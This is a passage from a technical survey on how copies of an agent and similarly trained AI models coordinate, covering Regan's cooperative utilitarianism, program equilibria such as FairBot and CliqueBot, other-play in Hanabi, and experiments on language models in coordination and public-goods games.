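Copies can coordinate more easily than Regan's cooperators when several plans are equally good. Human cooperators may have to look for a cue that makes one plan stand out, and they may not notice the same cue. Copies can choose using any fixed order of the plans, however arbitrary, because they already share it.

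But copies do not necessarily share an aim. If a selfish person is copied, each copy may want money for itself. Dai's example involves no conflict because both copies receive the same amount. In a version of the one-pusher case where pushing is painful, two selfish copies might agree that exactly one of them should push, but each would prefer the other to do it. Regan's theory would not count them as cooperators unless both wanted the best overall result.

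A more important difference appears if a copy malfunctions. Suppose the best policy is for both to push, but a fault stops Poof from pushing. If Whiff does his part in the policy, he pushes alone and the result is 0. Under Regan's procedure, Whiff would discover the mistake, remove Poof from the group and hold back, for a result of 6.

Applied to a population of copies, the best-pattern rule requires each copy to do its part in the best policy for all of them, whatever the others actually do. The rule requires only an act, so Regan's impossibility proof applies to it, and it lacks the individual guarantee. Reliable copies avoid the bad result because none of them fails to do its part. A policy could allow for a known risk of malfunction by including it in the expected values, but Whiff would still not know whether Poof had malfunctioned on a particular occasion.

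### Improving a shared policy step by step

So far, the copies have compared all their policies and chosen the best. A learning system is more likely to start with some policy and improve it in small steps. It may stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, even if a very different policy would be better.

Game theorists had known since the 1970s that when all the agents in a game have the same payoff, the best combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved that in symmetric games of this kind, a policy shared by all the agents need only be a local optimum to be a Nash equilibrium. If no small change to the shared policy would improve the payoff, then no single agent could improve it by switching to any other policy, however different.

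We can see why by supposing that one agent could raise the expected value by switching alone. If every agent made the same switch with a tiny probability, usually nobody would switch, occasionally one agent would, and very rarely two or more would. The gain from single switches would outweigh any harm from the much rarer multiple switches. So a small change to the shared policy would have improved it, which means it was not a local optimum.

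In the one-pusher case, for example, if both copies push with probability 4/5, pushing and not pushing are both worth 3.2 to each copy, so neither can gain by changing its strategy while the other doesn't.

The button case shows how little this guarantees. If each copy independently pushes with probability *p*, the expected value is 10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)². It is 6 when *p* is 0, falls to 3.75 when *p* is 3/8, and rises to 10 when *p* is 1. Never pushing is therefore a local optimum. A method that improves the shared policy in small steps will end there if it starts with *p* below 3/8, even though it changes both copies at once.

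The theorem is thus the team counterpart of the individual guarantee. It ensures that each agent does the best it can given what the others do, but the team may still do worse than it could. Emmons and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for any learning method that finds a local optimum among shared policies, and show that it is robust to small changes in the payoffs or the policy.

Even the best shared policy can be unstable if the agents' policies are allowed to differ. Starting from 4/5 in the one-pusher case, suppose that Whiff's probability of pushing rises by a small amount *d* and Poof's falls by the same amount. The expected value becomes 3.2 + 5*d*². Neither change would help alone, but together they do, and the gain grows as the probabilities diverge. If Whiff is certain to push and Poof pushes with probability 3/5, the expected value is 3.4. Poof can then raise it to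 4 by never pushing. Emmons and colleagues found broad classes of games in which randomized local optima are unstable in this way, and they ran learning algorithms on a range of symmetric games to see how common this is.

### How much a missing label can cost

In the one-pusher case, the copies get 3.2 out of a possible 4 by randomizing separately. The loss can be far greater in larger teams. Suppose that an even number *n* of agents each choose A or B. The result is worth 1 if the first half all choose A and the second half all choose B, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. If the agents know their positions, a single policy can assign each of them a choice and produce a result worth 1.

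If the agents do not know their positions, each must choose A with the same probability *p*. Each of the two successful patterns then has a probability of *p*<sup>n/2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n/2</sup>. This is highest when *p* is 1/2, so the best expected value is 2/2<sup>n</sup>. With two agents, this is 1/2, as in Dai's example without the numbers. With four it is 1/8, and with ten it is 1/512.

The example is deliberately severe because success depends on exactly which agents choose A. If success only required exactly five of ten agents to choose A, no matter which five, randomizing would succeed about a quarter of the time, which is still much worse than the certain success that labels would bring. A team can avoid these losses and keep its shared program if each agent receives an input that specifies its part.

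### A person who forgets

A single person can be in the same position as a team of copies. Game theorists say that a player who forgets something he or she once knew or did has imperfect recall. Suppose that Whiff faces a button on Tuesday and again on Wednesday. He cannot tell which day it is, and on Wednesday he does not remember Tuesday's button. The values are the same as in the button case, with the two days in place of the two agents. Whiff has the same information both times, so he cannot plan to act differently on the two days, though he can randomize separately on each.

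His best policy is to push, which produces 10. This policy is an equilibrium between the two days, because holding back on only one would reduce the value to 0. As with teams, the best policy must be an equilibrium, because if changing his choice on one day would help, changing the policy slightly on both would help too. But never pushing is also an equilibrium, because if Whiff is not going to push on Wednesday, pushing on Tuesday would turn 6 into 0. A forgetful Whiff who considers each day separately can therefore choose correctly both times and still get only 6, whereas one who considers the policy as a whole will push.

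Regan treated one person at different times as separate agents who must identify each other as cooperators. The forgetful Whiff can skip that step if he knows that he will reason the same way on both days. But when the two days call for different acts, he still needs to know which day it is. With the values of the one-pusher case, his best policy without that information is to push with probability 4/5 each day, for an expected value of 3.2. If he had a calendar, he could push only on Tuesday and get 4.

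## How agents can recognise others who will cooperate

Whiff may not know whether Poof is a copy of him. Suppose Poof runs Whiff's program with probability *c* and otherwise never pushes. If Whiff's program pushes, the result is 10 when Poof is a copy and 0 when he is not, so pushing has an expected value of 10*c*. If the program holds back, Poof holds back whether or not he is a copy, and the result is 6. Whiff should therefore push only if *c* is greater than 0.6.

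The causal decision theorist needed a probability of only 3/8, because he treated Poof's choice as independent of his own. Bacharach's team reasoners needed 3/4, because their calculation included cases in which Whiff failed to reason as a team member and left Poof to push alone. Here Whiff knows which program he runs and is uncertain only about Poof.

If they could tell whether they were copies, they would push if they were and hold back if not, for an expected value of 10*c* + 6(1 − *c*). When *c* is 0.6, this is 8.4 instead of 6. The gain is smaller at higher and lower values, and is only 0.3 when *c* is 0.95.

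Hurley (2005), in *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, argued that the "unit of activity" in rational choice need not be an individual. A unit is whatever we calculate the consequences of, holding fixed what happens outside it. She held that people can rationally take part in collective units, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in Hi-Lo. Regan's group of cooperators fits her definition, since its members choose a plan while taking the behaviour of outsiders as given. But Whiff has to know who belongs to the unit before he can work out what it should do. Regan required him to have correct beliefs about this without explaining how he could get them. Computer scientists have studied one possible source of such beliefs, the other agent's program.

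### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. Most of the research concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In one standard version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

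J. V. Howard described a program in 1988 that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee had the same idea, and Tennenholtz later showed that two such programs form a program equilibrium. They cooperate with each other, so each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. The programs only compare two texts, so neither has to predict what the other will do.

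Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They warn that a population of CliqueBots would resemble a war between incompatible cliques, because any difference in the code leads to defection. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even adding a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs, is enough to cause defection. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but would then have to recognise the cooperators in advance.

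In the button case, two CliqueBots push and get 10, while two versions that differ only by a comment hold back and get 6. Against a program that always pushes, CliqueBot holds back because the code is different, and the result is 0 when pushing would have produced 10. The copy test therefore lacks the individual guarantee.

CliqueBot could avoid this mistake by running the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each has to run a program that runs a program, and so on without end, like the endless checks in one of the procedures that Regan rejected. The regress will eventually stop if each program has a small chance of pushing without running the other. However, Whiff will then occasionally push alone when the other agent never pushes.

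In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue that programs that run each other are more practical than programs that search for proofs. They also argue that these programs are more robust than copy tests, because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave alike. The paper extends an earlier design by Oesterheld that did not generally work with three or more players. It also proves that, without a shared source of randomness, such programs cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

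Readable code does not guarantee a good result, even when it leads to no mistakes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore what they read. So two programs that never push are still in equilibrium, with a result of 6. Readable code makes mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, which it otherwise would not be. In the button case, the best result was already stable, and the difficulty is avoiding the other stable result.

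### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about whole numbers that can be used to express statements about programs. If everything the system proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

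Suppose that Whiff and Poof both run FairBot, with pushing as cooperation, so each pushes only if he can prove that the other will. Both push, although it seems that they would search for a proof in vain and hold back. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such agents would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

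The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove the statement "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the claim that both agents push. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof that Whiff pushes, Poof will find it and push. If there is a proof that Poof pushes, Whiff will find it and push.
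2. A proof that both push would yield a proof about each of them. So if it is provable that both push, then both push.
3. The system can prove step 2, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both push.
5. Whiff and Poof find this proof, and both push.

Step 4 can be proved without assuming that either agent will push, so it is not circular, although it may still look that way. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the proof. Logicians have a standard way to construct a sentence, Ψ, that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then both push". Suppose that Ψ is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. From these two results it can prove that both push, and by step 2 they do push. So if Ψ is provable, then both push. This is equivalent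 to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and so both push.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that two FairBots form a program equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages and with some that use a different formal system.

The result depends on what each program tries to prove. Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". If two CUPODs can search for long enough proofs, both defect, because Löb's theorem leads them to prove that they will. This happens even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot, since it cooperates by default. In the button case, two CUPODs would hold back and get 6.

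Another of their programs cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates", and two of these programs also cooperate with each other. Regan had found such a conditional too weak to support Whiff's argument about Poof. It is enough here because a program in Whiff's place pushes whenever it proves the conditional, so if the proof system proves only truths, Poof pushes too.

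### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues mostly worked with agents that could search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to *k* characters. Suppose P(*k*) is a claim about programs with this limit, and a proof system can prove, for every *k*, that P(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then the system can prove P(*k*) for every sufficiently large *k*, if *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. If programs can check proofs efficiently, *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write *k*.

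Two FairBots with a large enough limit therefore cooperate, and they always stop searching after a finite number of steps. If the limit is too small for any useful proof, both defect. Too small a limit can have the opposite effect on CUPOD. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving even that program's behaviour takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

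Critch also showed that two programs need not be alike to cooperate. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search through longer proofs when the other's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits on proof length are high enough. Critch and colleagues extended the result to programs that randomise. If each program cooperates with probability 0.9 once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

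Searching for a proof by checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues point out that programmers could put the required proof at the start of the search, so both programs would find it almost immediately. But the proof depends on how each program works, so this is easiest when the programmers have agreed on a common design. Critch and colleagues left open how to build a version that runs on an ordinary computer and how much the two programs could differ.

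It can be hard to predict what different programs will do when they meet, even if their code is short and readable. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a program like FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this by transposing the two actions, and they checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. Swapping "push" and "hold back" turns each program into the other, so there is a short enough proof that CUPOD pushes if and only if there is an equally short proof that FairBot holds back. If both proofs existed, FairBot would find the one about CUPOD and push, so the proof that FairBot holds back would have a false conclusion. Neither proof can therefore exist in a system that proves only truths, and each program falls back on its default. FairBot holds back and CUPOD pushes, so they get 0 in the button case.

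Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use similar reasoning. Suppose two institutions inspect each other's rules and culture, and find that each will cooperate once it is confident the other will. They could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, and the prediction would be self-fulfilling. The statement would not be a contract, since it would add no penalty for defecting. Unlike the agreement between two act utilitarians that Regan considered, it relies on a rule that each institution has already adopted and the other has verified.

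### Cooperating according to similarity

Agents rarely have complete access to each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies agents that receive only a noisy measure of how different their programs are. In its simplest example, each player in a prisoner's dilemma chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number they receive is no higher than that threshold. Each player's number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a separately drawn random amount between 0 and 1.

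If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose that each gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and that a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. A player who lowers his threshold to 0.9 defects 20% of the time, but the gap between their thresholds also makes the other player defect 10% of the time. His expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so he has no reason to make the change.

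In the button case, the same small difference between thresholds would reduce the expected value from 10 to 7.32, whereas the copy test would reduce it to 6. But Whiff and Poof may also have matching thresholds that are too low. If both thresholds are 0.8, each pushes 80% of the time, and the expected value is 6.64. Neither can raise it by changing only their own threshold, because any change would widen the gap and make the other push less often. It is also an equilibrium for both thresholds to be 0, in which case neither ever pushes.

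Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, similarity can support any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as a hostile opponent could hold them to. They also found conditions under which the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff and any equally good equilibrium gives the same payoffs. One condition is that each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The button case does not meet this condition, because if Whiff pushes, the value rises by 10 when Poof also pushes and falls by 6 when he does not.

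*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) represents similarity as the probability *b* that if one player changes strategy, the other makes the same change. If Whiff and Poof are both holding back, switching to pushing has an expected value of 10*b*, so holding back is an equilibrium only if *b* is at most 0.6, the same threshold as before. Pushing is an equilibrium at every level of similarity. But the paper also proves that there is a symmetric game with no equilibrium of this kind for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1, so agents that are almost copies may have no stable way to behave even where exact copies do.

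Learning to use a similarity signal is also difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, with each network learning in turn to respond to the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, because a network gains by cooperating with similar networks only if its opponent already does the same. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached an equilibrium with partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and full defection gives −5.

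The networks became less cooperative during the later training. The researchers also warn that this method may produce networks that cooperate with opponents too different from themselves. A network that has learned to tell copies from random opponents may not recognise a trained opponent that defects.

In Duclaux and colleagues' more general account of partial information, each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted. In the button case, Whiff's program could push whenever it receives a probability above 0.6 that Poof's program is a copy of it. But if Poof's program is a copy and receives a lower probability that Whiff's program matches it, Poof may hold back while Whiff pushes. Recognition therefore has to be mutual, as in Regan's theory.

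### Comparison with Regan's procedure

Agents who follow Regan's procedure P recognise other cooperators perfectly, partly because anyone who forms a false belief has not followed the procedure. The methods for programs show what happens when agents have to rely on their evidence.

| Method | Does it end? | Whom does it recognise? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure P | Yes, after finitely many steps | All and only those who follow P correctly |
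| Exact-copy test | Yes, after one comparison | Only copies, so it misses other cooperators |
| Proof search with a length limit | Yes, when it finds a proof or reaches the limit | Only agents that will cooperate, but not all of them |
| Noisy similarity | Yes, after one reading | It can miss cooperators and accept others by mistake |

FairBot comes closest to P, but it recognises only agents whose cooperation it can prove. If Poof is going to push but his code is too complex to analyse within the limit, Whiff holds back and they get 0. Removing the limit would not solve this completely. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs that use successively stronger assumptions to decide whether to cooperate. Any program of the general type they study that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with every program past some point in the series.

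FairBot also recognises some agents that Regan would not call cooperators, such as a program that always pushes. This does no harm, because under Regan's theory Whiff would take that program's behaviour as given and push too.

The methods also differ in what an agent checks. Someone following P checks whether others have reasoned correctly, and never checks directly whether a fellow cooperator will push. Regan rejected a step in which Whiff had to decide whether Poof was making a mistake at that same step, because the answer depended on whether Whiff was making one. FairBot does check directly whether the other agent will push, by searching for a proof, and Löb's theorem shows that this need not be circular. There is a definite answer to whether a proof of a certain length exists, even if the proof is about two programs searching for it.

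Reading code is also compatible with Regan's assumption that neither agent can influence the other. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers that print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, because each is computed from code that existed beforehand.

### Agents with a common aim

Most of these methods were designed for agents with different goals, whereas Regan's cooperators all want the best overall result. This difference affects which program is preferable. Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, since FairBot could get more by defecting against them. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

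In the button case, PrudentBot would not push if paired with a program that always pushes, so the result would be 0. FairBot would push, and the result would be 10. Whiff has nothing to gain by exploiting Poof, because they both assign the same value to each outcome.

However, a common aim does not determine which programs people should run. Two people who want the best result could choose FairBot and CUPOD, or two programs that never push. Hayward found the same difficulty in choosing between kinds of reason. A designer who writes both programs can give both agents FairBot, but separate designers have to coordinate with each other first.

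Agents who recognise each other as cooperators also need a way to divide up different tasks. Barasz and colleagues list games with several good joint outcomes as an open problem. In the one-pusher case, two FairBots would both push and get 3 instead of 4. If the program instead pushed only when it could prove that the other agent would hold back, two identical copies would both hold back and get 0. They could not both push, because each would then have proved something false about the other. To get 4, they would still need labels or some other difference that determines which one should push.

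## Experiments with similarly trained models

Systems that cannot read each other's code might still coordinate if their developers trained them similarly. Two instances of one model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, while two models from separate training runs may share only the training method. In experiments so far, both kinds of pair have often failed to coordinate.

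### The lever that pays less

In *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied agents that have to coordinate with partners they have never met. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. The reward for choosing the same lever is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

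Researchers usually train agents for such games by self-play, in which one learning system controls both players and improves their joint score. Each training run settles on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, but nothing distinguishes these levers, so the choice varies by chance between runs. Two agents from separate runs therefore match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. If both chose the odd lever, they would get 0.9 every time.

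This is Regan's problem of several equally good plans, and the lever worth 0.9 is a slightly worse plan that stands out. It would be the better choice even if it were worth only 0.12. Agents do not learn to choose it from self-play, because an agent's training partner always settles on the same lever as the agent.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, trains each agent to do well with a partner who may have broken the ties differently. It looks for the pair of policies, π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub>, with the highest value of

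E<sub>φ</sub>[*J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>))]

*J* is the expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. If the policy is to pull one of these, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the expected score is 1/9. The odd lever has no equivalent, so shuffling does not affect it and the score is 0.9. Across 30 training runs, agents trained by other-play settled on the odd lever, so they could coordinate with one another.

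Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better with a different training rule, provided that the game has no labels to break ties. The designers need not discuss any particular game, but they must settle on the same rule and recognise the same symmetries. Other-play also yields slightly less than copies from a single run could get, since they would all choose the same lever and get 1.0.

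### Playing Hanabi with strangers

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to complete five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on a limited supply of hints about colour and number. Agents that train together often give these hints private meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), one player hints "blue" to get a partner to play the first card from the left.

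The researchers trained twelve agents by each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then paired agents trained by the same method and had each pair play 10,000 games. The basic method was an existing form of self-play. A second method added other-play, a third added the task of predicting which cards were playable, and a fourth added both.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with agents from other runs |
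|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained by basic self-play played very well with their training partners but were almost useless when paired with agents they hadn't trained with. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Both had learned the game by the same method, but the meaning each learned for the hint depended on chance.

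Other-play removed much of this problem by shuffling the colours during training, so that no convention could depend on one particular colour. Some arbitrary conventions remained, and one agent still used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The prediction task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, which suggests that agents also coordinate better when they rely on what the cards show rather than on private signals.

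Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an agent trained by self-play and one with an agent trained by other-play and the prediction task. They averaged 9.15 with the first and 15.75 with the second. The trial was small, but it suggests that the better agents had learned more than a code shared by similarly trained agents.

Later methods have nearly closed the gap. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) report that the best specialised agents now score more than 24 with unfamiliar partners, while experienced human players score more than 20. The strongest agents built on large language models average only about 15, even with extra software that makes deductions for them and a more lenient way of scoring lost games.

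### Whether language models give the same answer

Language models might do better at the lever game than at Hanabi, because they learn from human writing and can use the kind of cue Schelling described. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions from each city. Depending on the instructions, participants simply picked an answer, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to choose the same answer as someone else.

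The researchers ran each question 90 times per model, using three random orders of the answers. They measured coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of possible answers. Random choice scores 1 on average. If 90 of 100 people answer "heads" and 10 answer "tails", two of them match with a probability of about 0.82, so the score is about 1.64.

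The main comparison covered seven models from three families. When told simply to pick, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage narrowed when they were told to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from giving similar answers even when they aren't trying to coordinate. Regan would not call this cooperation, although it can produce the same result.

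Models from the same family matched considerably more often than models from different families, because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help. When Aharon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B reason more before answering, it often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. Position is a poor cue when the order is random, since another instance may see a different option first.

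Changing the prompt made more difference. Asking the models for the answer most salient to people had little effect, but asking for the answer most culturally relevant to people brought them up to or above the human level on both sets of questions. The models evidently had information that would help them match, but did not use it when the prompt only asked them to coordinate.

### Telling a model that its partner is identical

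Hayler and colleagues tested coordination more directly with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong guess loses them 10. Alice can remove the wall by giving up 5 points, or signal without losing any by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also end the game to gain 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess to earn half a point.

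Alice and Bob get 10 if they both take "on" to mean "cat", or if they both take it to mean "dog". These plans are equally good, and strangers have no way to choose between them. If Alice and Bob share a convention with probability *r*, and Bob always guesses, signalling has an expected value of 10*r* − 10(1 − *r*), or 20*r* − 10. Removing the wall gives them 5 for certain, so they should signal only if *r* is greater than 3/4.

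Two instances of one model ought to be able to meet this condition. If the model consistently treats one convention as natural, the instances playing Alice and Bob will agree on it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for "cat" in both roles, and so coordinated with itself. But when it signalled to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean "dog". In its written reasoning, each model described its own convention as the usual one, although Gemini also wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer it.

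To see whether other models could use the same strategy, Hayler and colleagues told each one that it was playing with an identical instance of itself. They gave each model the same situation 100 times to estimate how it played. Before being told this, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it played Alice. Afterwards it did so about 5% of the time, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob could learn nothing from the light, so a guess was worth 0 on average. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but now did so about half the time.

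GPT-5.2 may have treated the two animals as separate problems. Turning on the light can seem a natural way to indicate a cat when Alice sees a cat, and a dog when she sees a dog. The first version of Dai's decision theory had a similar weakness, because it chose an output for each input separately. Alice needs to choose a whole mapping from animals to signals, and Bob needs to use the same mapping in reverse. Telling a model that its partner is identical does not help if the model fails to do this.

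Some models also behaved differently when the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", or translated the game into German, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Instances with identical weights can therefore act on different policies if one reads about the game in English and the other in German.

Newer models were not consistently better. Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, as agents without a shared convention should. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

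### Programs written by the same model

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that played both roles in each game. They then paired the Alice from one program with the Bob from another. Pairs from the same program generally scored well, and pairs from separately written programs scored worse, even when the same model had written both. The same model may therefore write two successful plans that are incompatible with each other.

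Many of the programs relied on the order of the words. Some matched the first item in "cat, dog" with the first in "on, off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they paired "off" with "cat". Alphabetical order is no more reliable, because it can change with the language. In German, the word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

In another of their games, one lever paid 1.01 and a different lever had a big red arrow. Either could serve as a cue, but the players had to use the same one. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid most, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Hu and colleagues had deliberately left their levers unlabelled, so their agents could use only the payoffs. Labels with ordinary meanings give language models more cues to coordinate on, but the models may then follow different cues.

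### Principles that developers could share

Other-play works because designers agree on a training rule before they know which games their agents will face. Hayler and colleagues tried something similar with language models by adding a short set of coordination principles to the prompt. Their hand-written version told agents to avoid any plan that depended on an arbitrary convention. An agent could check a plan by asking whether an equivalent signal would work just as well, or whether two players in the same position could swap roles.

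The table gives average scores for pairs of instances of the same model. Cat and Dog has one round. The other game has a similar structure, with levers instead of animals, but it lasts ten rounds, so players can establish a convention as they go.

| Game | Model | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
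| Ten-round game | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 |
| Ten-round game | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 |

The principles led both models to remove the wall every time in the single round and to take the equivalent safe option in all ten rounds of the longer game. In the longer game this was a mistake, because without the principles the models had usually established a convention and earned far more. Hayler and colleagues regard excessive caution as better than relying on conventions that a partner may not share, but they accept that avoiding both remains an open problem.

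An agent following Regan's procedure would distinguish these cases by considering who its partner is and what the partner understands. Two agents with an established convention should use it, while two strangers should remove the wall. The hand-written principles don't make this distinction, so they protect strangers but make things worse for agents who could have coordinated.

The researchers also had a language model search for better principles by repeatedly proposing and testing new ones. The resulting text was about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written version and told agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. The new version worked better than the hand-written one for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains when programs by different models played together, but it did not improve the match between separately written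 programs by the same model. All these methods require independent developers to adopt the same text, which is itself a coordination problem, although people can discuss it in advance.

### Experiments that also test generosity

Many experiments with language models use games in which the players have partly different interests. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. People who play repeatedly often solve this by taking turns. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Elif Akata and colleagues had three versions of GPT play against one another and against simple fixed strategies. The models did poorly in games that required coordination. GPT-4, the strongest of them, did badly even against a partner that alternated between the options.

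The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that coordination improved significantly when the prompt had the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in repeated play, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfectly coordinated by the end, GPT-4o achieved moderate coordination, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages between agents consistently improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in the Battle of the Sexes.

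These results are only partly relevant to Whiff and Poof, because a player who insists on a preferred option may understand how to coordinate but be unwilling to give way. If the two matching outcomes have the same total value, players who cared only about the total would again face Regan's problem of several best plans.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested willingness to share rather than coordination. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each point contributed gives each player 0.8 points. It therefore lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.2 but raises the total by 0.6, whatever the other player does. An act utilitarian would contribute everything, without having to predict the other player's choice.

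Long and Teplica first paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told the models to prioritise either the common good or their own payoff, or gave them only the rules. In half the games, they also told each model, falsely, that it was playing against itself. They ran 100 games for each combination of prompts in each condition.

When both models had instructions to pursue the common good, telling them they were playing themselves reduced their average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both had instructions to be selfish, it increased contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points. But when the researchers repeated the study with reworded prompts, no reminders of the opponent's identity and no request for reasoning, the average differences were at most about 1.3 points and the earlier pattern largely disappeared.

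Their last study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game and 50 games per condition. The conditions differed only in whether the prompt identified the other players as the same model or described them as other AI agents. Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more per round when it was instructed to pursue the common good and the prompt identified the others as Sonnet 4. When the others were identified as the same model, instances of Qwen3 instructed to be selfish also contributed more, but selfish instances of Llama 4 contributed less. The differences for GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

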